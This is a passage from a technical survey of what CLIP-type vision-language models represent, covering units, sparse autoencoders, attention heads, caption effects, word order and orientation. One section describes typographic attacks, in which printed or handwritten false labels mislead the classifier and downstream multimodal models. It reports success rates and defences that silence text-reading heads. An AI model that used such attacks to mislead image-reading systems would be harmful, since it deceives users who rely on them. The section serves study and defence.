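Here g(x) is the list of activations in the lower layer, f computes the unit's activation from that list, and w holds the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which each lower activation raises the unit's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose a lower-layer entry detects eyes and has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1 in the probe for faces. It adds 6 to the second term if it raises the unit's activation at a rate of 3, and nothing if it has no effect on the unit. The search therefore favours parts of faces that also activate the unit. But the researcher chose the theme, so a picture of a face doesn't show that the unit responds to faces more than to other things.

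With these tools, Goh and colleagues sorted units into families, including:

- **People.** A Jesus Christ unit responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. Most people that CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a unit in every CLIP model they examined.
- **Regions.** These units respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. They make up roughly 4% of the layer.
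- **Emotions.** A surprise unit responds to shocked faces, even when mostly hidden, and to "OMG".
- **Art styles.** These units respond to the way someone drew, rendered or photographed an image.
- **Counting.** These units respond to a certain number of copies of the same person or thing.

To estimate how typical such units are, the team classified 50 units from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable, while 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% made no sense to them. With a sample this small, the interpretable share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. That share also depends on the researchers' judgement, so it isn't comparable with Network Dissection's counts for AlexNet.

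As in AlexNet, a unit's strongest responses can be unrepresentative. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the highest activations, but at medium levels, which are far more common, the unit responded mostly to people's ethnicity. For the Trump unit, they labelled about 650 images and found that over 90% of those with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. This figure measures only the precision of the strongest responses, a measure that Gale and colleagues criticised in AlexNet. Goh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for all their plots of this kind.

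CLIP can combine units to represent many more things than single units do. English has more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units, so Goh and colleagues calculated which units raise the similarity between an image and a sentence such as "I am feeling bored". For "bored", the main ones were a relaxed unit and a grumpy unit. When they artificially raised the activation of the top unit for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, the score for the emotion word rose, so CLIP's output depends on these units, at least in that artificial setting. They also fitted a classifier for the ImageNet classes that used only three units per class on average. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of images.

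OpenAI's researchers could not find a unit for everything CLIP recognises. The model could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco unit. They also could not explain the recognition as a combination of units for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information is encoded as a direction in the space of activations, or in some more complicated form.

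If CLIP can recognise San Francisco through zero-shot classification, the text vector for "a photo taken in San Francisco" is a direction that represents the city. The researchers couldn't find a short list of units with clear meanings that accounts for this direction. A catalogue of units can therefore miss much of what CLIP represents.

### Shared concepts or sums of detectors

A multimodal unit may simply add up separate detectors. For example, a Spider-Man unit could work like this:

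activation = max(0, w₁ · word + w₂ · spider + w₃ · costume − b)

where "word", "spider" and "costume" are the outputs of three earlier detectors, the weights are positive and b is a threshold. If each detector can exceed the threshold alone, the unit responds to the written word, to a spider and to the costume, and so passes the test for a multimodal unit. No earlier part of the network has to represent what the three have in common.

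Some units look like sums of separate detectors. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. These share little except their first letters, so the unit seems to have begun as a detector for similar spellings and later come to respond to the pictures that go with each word. Other units are harder to explain by spelling, such as one that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "banana" and "lemon". A sum could still produce this, but it would need a separate detector for each word, and something in training must have grouped those detectors together.

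Captions can explain the grouping. A caption that mentions Spider-Man may accompany a film still, a comic panel or a photograph of a poster, and caption matching trains the encoder to move all three towards similar text vectors. The loss doesn't depend on whether the encoder does this through one abstract feature or by adding up several detectors.

Image classifiers also have units that respond to several things. Goh and colleagues mention one in Inception v1 that responds to both cars and cat heads. If CLIP's units are also sums of detectors, the networks differ in which detectors they combine. The evidence supports the claim that CLIP often groups things that people mention together, but it doesn't establish that a single unit represents an abstract concept.

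### Vision transformers trained with and without captions

The units in Inception and CLIP come from different architectures, which makes the effect of the training objective harder to isolate. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by comparing vision transformers trained as image classifiers with those from CLIP.

Researchers used feature visualization to generate images that maximise a unit's total activation over all patches. They applied random shifts, colour changes and noise during the search to avoid fragile patterns, then paired each image with the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most.

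The method produced uninterpretable pictures for most parts of the transformer. It worked in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately and temporarily expand its vector from 768 numbers to 3,072. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the larger space lets the network represent features in separate units when it would otherwise have to mix them in the same ones.

In both kinds of transformer, early units responded to edges and textures, and later units responded to objects. The late units in the classifiers responded to single objects or common backgrounds. In CLIP, some late units responded to objects that look different but share a theme. For one unit, the search produced skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. For another, the search produced a disco ball, and the photographs showed loudspeakers, a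 record player and a performer. Ghiasi and colleagues interpret these as units for morbidity and music.

They also link some CLIP units to descriptive phrases. One unit responded to scenes photographed from above, and another to many copies of the same object. A third responded to images made of several panels with sharp borders, and they connect this response to captions such as "before and after". However, that unit was in the transformer's fifth layer, and the sharp borders alone could explain its response.

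Ghiasi and colleagues report finding no such phrase-related units in the classifiers, but they show selected pictures rather than a count, so a reader can't tell how many CLIP units have a theme or how thoroughly they searched the classifiers. The comparison makes architecture an unlikely explanation for the themed units. But CLIP also learned from different images than the classifiers did, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the web images.

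### Sparse autoencoders

Searching unit by unit misses features that lie along other directions, and the feature for San Francisco may be one of them. Researchers can look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to CLIP and DINOv2.

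For an activation vector x with d numbers, the autoencoder computes n features, where n is much larger than d:

f(x) = max(0, W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

It then tries to reconstruct the original vector from them:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the network's representation, and the matching entry of f(x) is the amount of it present in x. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

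The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features with strength λ. Suppose the only remaining error lies along one dictionary direction of length 1 and has size r. Setting the corresponding feature to a gives a loss of (r − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = r − λ/2, or at zero if r is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes contributions smaller than λ/2 and shrinks larger ones by λ/2. Stevens and colleagues keep every column of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking its features and lengthening the columns.

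The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on 100 million vectors of image patches from ImageNet. Each vector had 768 numbers and came from the second-to-last layer of a 12-layer CLIP transformer. The researchers chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the resulting features, so the features partly reflect what they found easy to interpret.

One CLIP feature responded to the Rio de Janeiro cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Stevens and colleagues searched the DINOv2 dictionary for a match. The closest feature responded to Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. They also looked for a match to a CLIP feature that responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature didn't respond to some of the examples,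 and the photographs that activated it most didn't show crashes.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with language leads to cultural knowledge and to concepts that don't depend on visual style. Their examples are consistent with this, but they chose the examples by manual inspection and always started from a CLIP feature. A feature picked because it looks good in one dictionary will often have a worse match in another, even if the two networks are equally rich. Searching for CLIP matches to appealing DINOv2 features would have tested for this effect. The apparently missing information could also be spread over several DINOv2 features or be decodable with a linear probe.

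The comparison also can't isolate the effect of language, because CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different images. A network trained on few pictures of Brazil might lack a Brazil feature regardless of its loss. And DINOv2 is an image-only self-supervised model, so its features don't show what an ImageNet classifier would have learned.

An autoencoder also lets researchers test whether a readout relies on a feature. Stevens and colleagues changed one feature, reconstructed the vector and added back the original reconstruction error x − x̂. Turning off feature j this way subtracts only fⱼ(x) times its dictionary direction from the vector. They trained a linear classifier for 200 bird species on CLIP's vectors. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature, the classifier relabeled a blue jay as a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature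 made a classifier label sandy areas as ground or water, with little change elsewhere.

These tests are better evidence than the top images alone, but they concern colours, materials and objects, and they worked in both networks. The contrast between CLIP and DINOv2 depends on the Brazil and accident features, and the published examples include no such test for those.

Even a feature with an obvious label may respond to something narrower. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a "dog" feature in CLIP might use evidence from the whole animal or just its fur. To tell which, they took two crops of an image, shifted by one patch, and compared where the feature was active in the area the crops shared. Features tied to local detail stay active at the same spot in the image, while features that depend on wider context tend to move, even though the shared pixels are identical.

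Most CLIP features were stable and local, but a distinct, smaller group moved. Ro and colleagues removed each group in turn and found that the local features mainly carry fine spatial detail, while the others carry information about the whole scene. The accident feature is a good candidate for this test because it also responds to damaged metal in general. The cartoons suggest that metal texture isn't the full explanation, but a local cue such as a crumpled outline could still be enough.

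One common score rates a feature by how similar its most activating images are, as measured by an encoder's vectors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that this score depends strongly on the encoder. If an encoder places all images in a narrow range of directions, even unrelated images have similar vectors and every feature scores well. A higher score for CLIP than for an image-only model may therefore reflect how CLIP's vectors are distributed.

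### Describing parts of CLIP with text

To label the attention heads in their Waterbirds test, Gandelsman and colleagues used CLIP's own text encoder. They first wrote the image vector as

image vector = Σ (attention contributions) + Σ (feed-forward contributions) + a constant

Researchers can split each attention contribution further by head and by image patch. These terms all lie in the space shared with text, so any of them can be compared directly with a sentence's vector.

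Most of the direct contributions come from the last four attention layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all feed-forward contributions with their averages in one large model, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. To label the heads in those four layers, they used a procedure called TextSpan:

1. Collect a head's contributions for many images, and the text vectors of about 3,500 descriptions written by ChatGPT.
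2. Find the description along whose vector the contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining text vectors.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

TextSpan gave some heads lists of descriptions with a clear theme. One head's top descriptions were of shapes, including "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval". Other heads specialised in colours, textures, places, single letters or the number of objects. A search that compared images using only the counting head's contributions returned pictures with the same number of objects. But many heads had no clear theme, and TextSpan can only choose from the descriptions it is given.

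With 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by averages, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. This is limited evidence that the descriptions' content matters, because each head's contribution varies in only about 64 dimensions (1,024 numbers divided among 16 heads), and 60 suitable directions would cover nearly all of them, whatever their labels. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison in which ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than random directions did, for every number of descriptions tried.

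The decomposition counts only direct contributions, so it overlooks units that act through later layers. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt traced individual feed-forward units through the later attention heads to the output and described each unit's effect as a combination of a few texts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) adapts the approach to the convolutional versions of CLIP, where Goh and colleagues found multimodal units. Because these versions have few attention heads, each head handles several concepts, so the method splits the image vector into contributions from each unit-head pair.

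Specialised heads are not unique to CLIP. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to networks without a text encoder by learning linear maps from their contributions into CLIP's space. They then looked for the ten components most associated with location but not with birds and replaced their contributions with averages. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination rose in every network they tested, including these:

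| Network | Training | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | images and captions | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | ImageNet labels | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | ImageNet images, no labels | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | larger image collection, no labels | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Components that carry information about location therefore also form in networks trained without captions. The text labels are less reliable outside CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues checked DeiT's labels against descriptions obtained from its own ImageNet classification layer, and on average only 18.5% of the top ten matched exactly.

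They also replaced whole layers with averages, starting from the last. ImageNet accuracy collapsed quickly for CLIP and DINOv2 but declined gradually for DeiT and DINO, which seem to store the same useful features in many layers. DINO behaved like the ImageNet classifiers even though it was trained without labels, so the training images are a more likely cause of this redundancy than the classification loss. However, the test used ImageNet photographs, the kind of images DeiT and DINO were trained on.

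### Features of images and features of text

A feature in CLIP's shared space may be more active for images, more active for captions or equally active for both. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measured this with a modality dominance score. For feature k and m image-caption pairs, it is

R(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢₖ / (aᵢₖ + bᵢₖ)

where aᵢₖ is the feature's activation for image i and bᵢₖ its activation for the caption. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only captions do. This is a different question from whether a unit is multimodal in Goh's sense, which concerns words that appear inside an image.

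Yan and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on vectors from both encoders. They called a feature image-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation above average, text-dominant if it was more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. They then picked two features from each group at random. One image-dominant feature responded to repeating patterns and the other to ocean blue. The text-dominant features responded to captions about happy couples and to strongly emotional language. The cross-modal features responded to people taking part in activities and to outdoor scenery, in both images and captions.

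Yan and colleagues report that most features are cross-modal, but this is largely guaranteed by the cut-offs, which lie one standard deviation either side of the average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of them fall in that range, whatever the average is. A feature can also get a middling score without responding to an image and its caption together. A feature that responds only to the image in half of the pairs and only to the caption in the other half scores 0.5, the same as one that responds equally to both in every pair.

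The groups were more meaningful for the autoencoder's features than for the coordinates of CLIP's own vectors. The autoencoder's image-dominant features grouped similar images together better than its text-dominant features did, whereas among CLIP's own coordinates, the text-dominant ones did better. The features for patterns and shades of blue suggest that CLIP keeps some visual properties that captions rarely describe in detail, even though its loss rewards only what helps match images with text.

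## What captions mention and what they omit

Caption matching trains an image encoder to record whatever helps distinguish the captions in a batch. If that is the main influence on what CLIP-type models represent, they should be highly sensitive to words printed in images, because web captions often repeat them. They should also neglect properties that captions rarely mention, such as the direction an animal faces. The evidence mostly supports both predictions, but CLIP also makes little use of information about who is doing what to whom, even though captions often include it.

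### Captions that repeat printed words

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues ran a text-recognition program on LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion image-caption pairs from the web. They found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of the pairs, the image and caption shared at least one exact word. About 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near matches to allow for recognition errors.

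Filtering with CLIP probably raised these numbers. LAION's makers dropped pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity below 0.28, and CLIP gives higher similarities when the caption repeats words printed in the image. Lin and colleagues tested this by painting over the shared words. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.299, but only to 0.334 when they instead painted over areas whose positions were copied from other images. In CC12M, a web collection filtered by rules instead of with CLIP, only 6% of caption words were printed in the image. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

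To test how repeated words affect a network, Lin and colleagues trained models on different samples of 3 million LAION pairs. One model was a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The other was BLIP, which learns both to match captions with images and to write them. They then trained BLIP further on each task. All scores are percentages.

| Training pairs | CLIP: ImageNet, zero-shot | BLIP: questions about printed words | BLIP: finding images from captions that mention printed words | BLIP: finding ordinary photographs from captions |
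| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 20.4 | 15.4 | 56.3 | 48.9 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 | 13.7 | 31.8 | 50.0 |
| Text in the image, none of it in the caption | 19.3 | 14.0 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1 | 19.3 | 67.3 | 37.8 |
| All caption words in the image | 1.2 | 18.5 | 61.8 | 33.6 |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Every image in the third sample contains text, but BLIP learned to read only slightly better from it than from images without text. It learned to read much better when the captions repeated the words in the images. Since the architecture and the loss stayed the same, this is good evidence that the captions affect what the network learns, and not only the images. But the images also differed between samples, which probably explains part of the large drop in ImageNet accuracy. Pairs with many repeated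 words tend to be book covers, posters and slides, which teach a network little about the objects in ImageNet, such as dogs.

Image-text pairs that CLIP scores highly can be poor training data. Lin and colleagues selected pairs whose similarity fell by at least 0.3 when they removed all the text from the images. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.376, but a ResNet-50 trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose similarity rose after the removal had a lower average similarity, 0.319, but training on them gave 18.1%. Printed words thus act like the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues pasted into images, except that they occur naturally.

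A CLIP-type model can learn to classify images without training on pictures that contain text. Lin and colleagues trained one on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text, and it reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. The average similarity between a picture of a word and the word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model, although raw similarities are not strictly comparable between models. *Less is More* (2023) also removes text from the training data, by filtering or blurring. To test the resulting models, it prints a wrong class name on each ImageNet photograph, usually the name of the class CLIP most often confuses with the right one.

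### Written words that override the object

If CLIP relies on printed words, adding a false label to an image should change its answer. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They printed a short text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then classified the altered photographs with a linear probe on CLIP's vectors. The text "trash" changed the probe's answer to waste container for 95.4% of the photographs, "shark" changed it to great white shark for 62.2%, and "meow" changed it to Siamese cat for 46.5%. The added text changed only about 8% of the pixels. Since the probe was a plain classifier for ImageNet's classes, the effect doesn't depend on CLIP's text encoder.

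Goh and colleagues searched for texts that worked well, so these rates are not typical. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) give a better estimate in *SCAM*. They photographed 660 kinds of object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and the model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. As a control, they covered the writing in the same photographs with the colour of the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models in percent.

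| Model | Training data | Writing covered | Writing visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | CommonPool XL | 99.5 | 74.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 |

OpenAI's two models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they chose the written word over the object more often than not. The ViT-L/14 trained on CommonPool, a collection of image-text pairs from the web, did far better, although it has the same architecture as OpenAI's and a similar loss.

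The choice of training pairs made a large difference even within one collection. A ViT-B/16 trained on the large CommonPool set without filtering scored 88.7% with the writing visible, while one trained on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated most similar scored 71.2%. This fits Lin's finding that CLIP gives higher ratings to captions that repeat words written in the image, so a filter based on CLIP passes the weakness on to the next model. But such filtering usually improves a model overall, so the model trained without it might have been less affected by the writing simply because it was weaker and couldn't read it well.

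Architecture has a smaller effect. Trained on LAION-2B, a vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide scored 74.7%, and an otherwise similar one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%, perhaps because smaller patches make letters easier to read. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between robustness and the number of weights, but they did find that larger notes lowered scores more.

### How CLIP stores and passes on written words

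CLIP can read letters to some extent, as well as recognise words it has often seen. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested this with pictures of random letter strings, which had almost certainly never appeared in its training data. CLIP picked the right string out of 20,000 in 61.8% of cases, compared with 76.4% for real words. Its image encoder also connects written words to their meaning. When Materzyńska and colleagues matched ImageNet photographs to pictures of the class names without using the text encoder, 10.6% of the matches were correct, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

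They then looked for the part of CLIP's image vector that carries spelling. They trained a matrix W that maps the 512 numbers to a shorter vector. To remove spelling, the training pulled a photograph towards a copy with a random word printed on it, and pushed pictures of words away from the words themselves. A penalty,

‖I − WWᵀ‖

keeps W close to a projection that doesn't stretch some directions and squash others. I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Without the penalty, ImageNet accuracy fell to 12.9%.

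With the penalty, the shortened vector of 256 numbers matched pictures of real words to their text with only 1.4% accuracy, down from 76.3%. Object recognition accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with false handwritten labels, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The reverse procedure, which keeps spelling and removes the rest, needed only 64 numbers to match words more accurately than the full vector (91.9%), and its ImageNet accuracy was 0.2%. Written words and objects therefore lie largely in separate directions of CLIP's output, so a readout that uses only the object directions can exclude most of the writing.

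In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later traced how the words get into that output. They printed wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and fitted linear probes to each layer of five OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. The object became gradually easier to decode with each layer. The written word was hard to decode in the first half of the network, then became much easier within a few layers. At the last layer, probes recovered the word with over 99% accuracy in every model.

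The jump comes just after a few attention heads that look mainly at text. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of the attention of the summary token, which supplies the image vector, falls on patches with text:

1. Take the head with the highest share.
2. Stop it from writing to the summary token.
3. Keep it switched off if accuracy on photographs with false labels rises and accuracy on ordinary ones stays within one percentage point of the original.
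4. Go on to the next head.

Hufe and colleagues removed at most 10.1% of a model's attention heads. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with false labels written on them rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on unaltered photographs changed by less than one point. They also varied how strongly the selected heads attended to the image patches. The more strongly the heads attended, the more likely the model was to choose the written word, so the model relies on the information in these heads and does not merely contain it. The strongest of these heads in the smallest model also responded to ordinary ImageNet photographs with watermarks or copyright tags.

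The method needs labelled photographs to decide which heads to keep. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, avoid this by taking random directions in each head's output and computing how much the patches with text contribute to them, compared with the other patches. They switch off heads that score clearly above the average for their layer. This reduced the share of images in which five OpenCLIP models named the written word from 31–53% to 7–31%, depending on the model and dataset. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) has the same aim but uses a sparse transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and adds tests with neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other realistic lettering.

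In some cases the altered models still named the written word in almost a third of the images, so heads or layers other than these must carry it too. When Liu and colleagues silenced the text heads in the encoders of three language models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by at most 1.7 points. Many language models read the patch vectors directly, so misleading words can still reach them that way.

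### Whether ImageNet classifiers have the same weakness

Goh and colleagues write that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal units, and OpenAI believed that earlier systems didn't have this weakness. But Goh and colleagues didn't test the attacks on any ImageNet classifier. The claim is plausible because nothing in ImageNet's labels connects the letters of "pizza" with the class "pizza", unless the word often appears in photographs of pizzas. Training on mirrored photographs also made letters a less reliable cue for AlexNet and VGG.

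ImageNet classifiers respond to lettering as a visual pattern. Zeiler and Fergus found units for it in their version of AlexNet. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many ImageNet classifiers rely on a Chinese watermark to recognise the class "carton", because the watermark is common in that class's training photographs. Writing can therefore mislead an ImageNet classifier, but nobody has shown that one responds to the meaning of a word it hasn't seen next to the object.

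To compare the two kinds of network fairly, an experimenter would print "pizza" on the same photographs for both and count how often the answer changes to "pizza". The experimenter would also need to test a nonsense word of the same length, because any printing covers part of the picture and may push a classifier towards classes with a lot of print, such as "book jacket". Until someone reports that test, only a good argument and indirect evidence support the claim that the networks differ.

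### Word order and relations

Captions often describe relations, as in "the horse is eating the grass". *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CLIP distinguishes this caption from "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right caption only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as badly when the two captions swapped the properties of two objects. A "bag of words" is a representation that records which words a text contains but not their order.

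One explanation is that caption matching hardly ever requires word order. If only one caption in a batch mentions a horse and grass, an encoder that ignores order can still match it to the right image. Order would matter only if another caption used the same words in a different order, which almost never happens in a random batch from the web. So the loss may not reward an encoder for recording something even when captions mention it.

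Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a version of each true caption with swapped words to the batch as a wrong answer. A text encoder that ignores word order gives both versions the same vector, so it can't bring the image-to-caption loss below ln 2, as with the two photographs captioned "my dog". Further training with these batches, which also contained similar images as wrong answers, raised accuracy on relations to about 80%.

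Part of that gain may come from learning which sentences are unlikely. A language model can reject a caption that says the grass is eating the horse without seeing the image. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that text-only models could beat CLIP-type models on several tests of this kind. They built a new test, also called SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are as fluent and plausible as the right ones. The scores below, from 2023, are the percentages that CLIP's ViT-B/32 got right before and after the training with swapped captions. Guessing gives 50%.

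| Change in the wrong caption | CLIP | With swapped captions in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another object | 91 | 93 |
| Another relation | 69 | 76 |
| Two objects swapped | 61 | 75 |
| Two properties swapped | 64 | 75 |

CLIP did well when the wrong caption named an object that wasn't in the picture, and poorly when the wrong caption used the same words as the right one in a different order. We would expect this if CLIP treated a caption as a bag of words, ignoring their order. The extra training still helped on the fairer test, but less than the earlier results had suggested.

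### Missing or unused information

When a model chooses the wrong caption, the image vector may lack the information needed, or the text vector may fail to pick it out. To examine the image vectors, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched in *Eyes Wide Shut?* for pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then wrote questions about how the photographs in each pair differed, such as in the direction an animal faces, the number of objects, their position, or the viewpoint. Language models that take images as input did badly on these questions. In early 2024, GPT-4V answered both questions correctly for 38.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.7% for people and 25% for guessing.

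The search only looked for pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't. The opposite search would probably have found pairs too, so the result doesn't show that CLIP's vectors are poorer overall. A similarity of 0.95 is also less extreme than it sounds. For two vectors of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1

so they lie about 0.32 apart, almost a third of the length of either vector. A text vector pointing along that difference could separate the two photographs easily, since zero-shot classification multiplies similarities by up to 100. The differences that Tong and colleagues found are not salient in CLIP, but they may still be decodable.

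In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used mainly computer-generated scenes to test whether CLIP's vectors record which property belongs to which object. Linear probes on the image vectors could distinguish, for example, a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Probes on the text vectors could do the same for captions. CLIP failed at this when it compared image vectors with text vectors. Applying a learned linear map to the text vectors recovered much of the missing accuracy, so for this kind of relation the vectors largely contained the information, but CLIP's comparison did not use it.

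The sticky-note tests give similar evidence for objects. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use the same OpenAI image encoder. When that encoder was paired with CLIP's own text encoder, it chose the object over the written word 33.9% of the time. LLaVA 1.6 scored about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion weights, and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The image encoder must have supplied enough information for the largest model to usually identify the object. However, LLaVA uses the encoder's patch vectors, which may contain information missing from the single vector that CLIP compares with captions.

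### Orientation

Orientation is a harder case for CLIP, because captions rarely mention it. Psychologists study how people handle orientation with mental rotation tasks, in which a person sees two pictures of an unfamiliar block figure and decides whether one is a rotated view of the other or of its mirror image. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, gave this task to four families of vision transformers. One was trained to classify images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The others were OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

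Mason and colleagues made 20,000 pairs of images for each of seven variants of the task, half of them rotated and half mirrored. Some pairs showed block figures, others strings of letters or invented symbols, and others a table with fruit. For every layer, they averaged each image's patch vectors and trained a small network to tell from a pair's two averages whether it was rotated or mirrored. This network is a more flexible readout than a linear probe.

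The ImageNet classifiers did worst overall. OpenCLIP did well, especially on text, and DINOv3 did about as well on text although it was not trained on captions. All four families distinguished rotated from mirrored text in earlier layers, but only OpenCLIP and DINOv3 still did so in the last layers. With the fruit and the simpler block figures, most models also did best in early or middle layers and lost the information towards the last layers. Only the largest DINOv3 could handle block figures rotated freely in space, and only around its 18th layer.

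CLIP did better than the classifiers, whose labels also omit orientation. It should have been the worst of the four networks if captions that omit orientation caused networks to discard it. One likely reason it did better is that all views of an object get the same class label, while a caption belongs to one particular image. Mason and colleagues suggest that captions may sometimes describe the viewpoint, but they didn't check how often this happens in LAION-2B. The classifiers also trained on mirrored images, which rewards ignoring the difference that the task tests. Mirroring can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv3's training included it too.

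Training without class labels is not enough to preserve orientation. Mason and colleagues also tested a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, and it failed at every layer. The four main families differed in their training images as well as their objectives, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the captions contributed. The test also measures only whether orientation can be decoded from the features. Results were much worse with the summary token than with the average over patches. CLIP matches captions using the summary token, so the orientation that its patches preserve may do little for zero-shot classification.

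### What better captions repair

Some of these weaknesses shrink when the captions change and the loss stays nearly the same. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) selected images whose captions state the correct number of objects, and added wrong captions that differed only in that number, such as "three dogs" in place of "five dogs". CLIP became much better at counting. It already had units and attention heads that respond to the number of objects, so the training may have mainly taught it to connect them with number words.

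Longer captions can help too. In *Dense and Aligned Captions (DAC) Promote Compositional Reasoning in VL Models*, Doveh, Arbelle and colleagues (2023) replaced web captions with machine-written ones that describe more of the image and match it better. CLIP did better on tests of relations and properties after further training on these captions. The full method also used deliberately wrong captions, as did the methods for word order and counting, so the extra detail accounts for only part of the improvement.

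The problem with printed words can be addressed by leaving out pairs whose captions repeat them, as Lin and colleagues did in one of their samples. This is a drawback for users who want a model to read signs, labels or documents, because BLIP learned little about reading text from the remaining pairs.

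## Shape, texture and colour

A common view is that ImageNet classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, while CLIP-type models rely more on shape. The usual argument is that the two training objectives reward different features. Two dog breeds can have nearly the same outline but different fur, so ImageNet's labels reward attention to fur. The caption "a cat" can accompany a photograph, a cartoon or a bronze statue, which share a shape but not a texture, so caption matching should reward attention to shape.

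The argument requires that classifiers really do rely more on texture than on shape, and that their labels cause this. It also requires that CLIP-type models rely on texture less than classifiers do, and that the captions explain the difference. Much of the evidence comes from one collection of 1,280 images, so its strength depends on how that collection was built.

### Cue-conflict images

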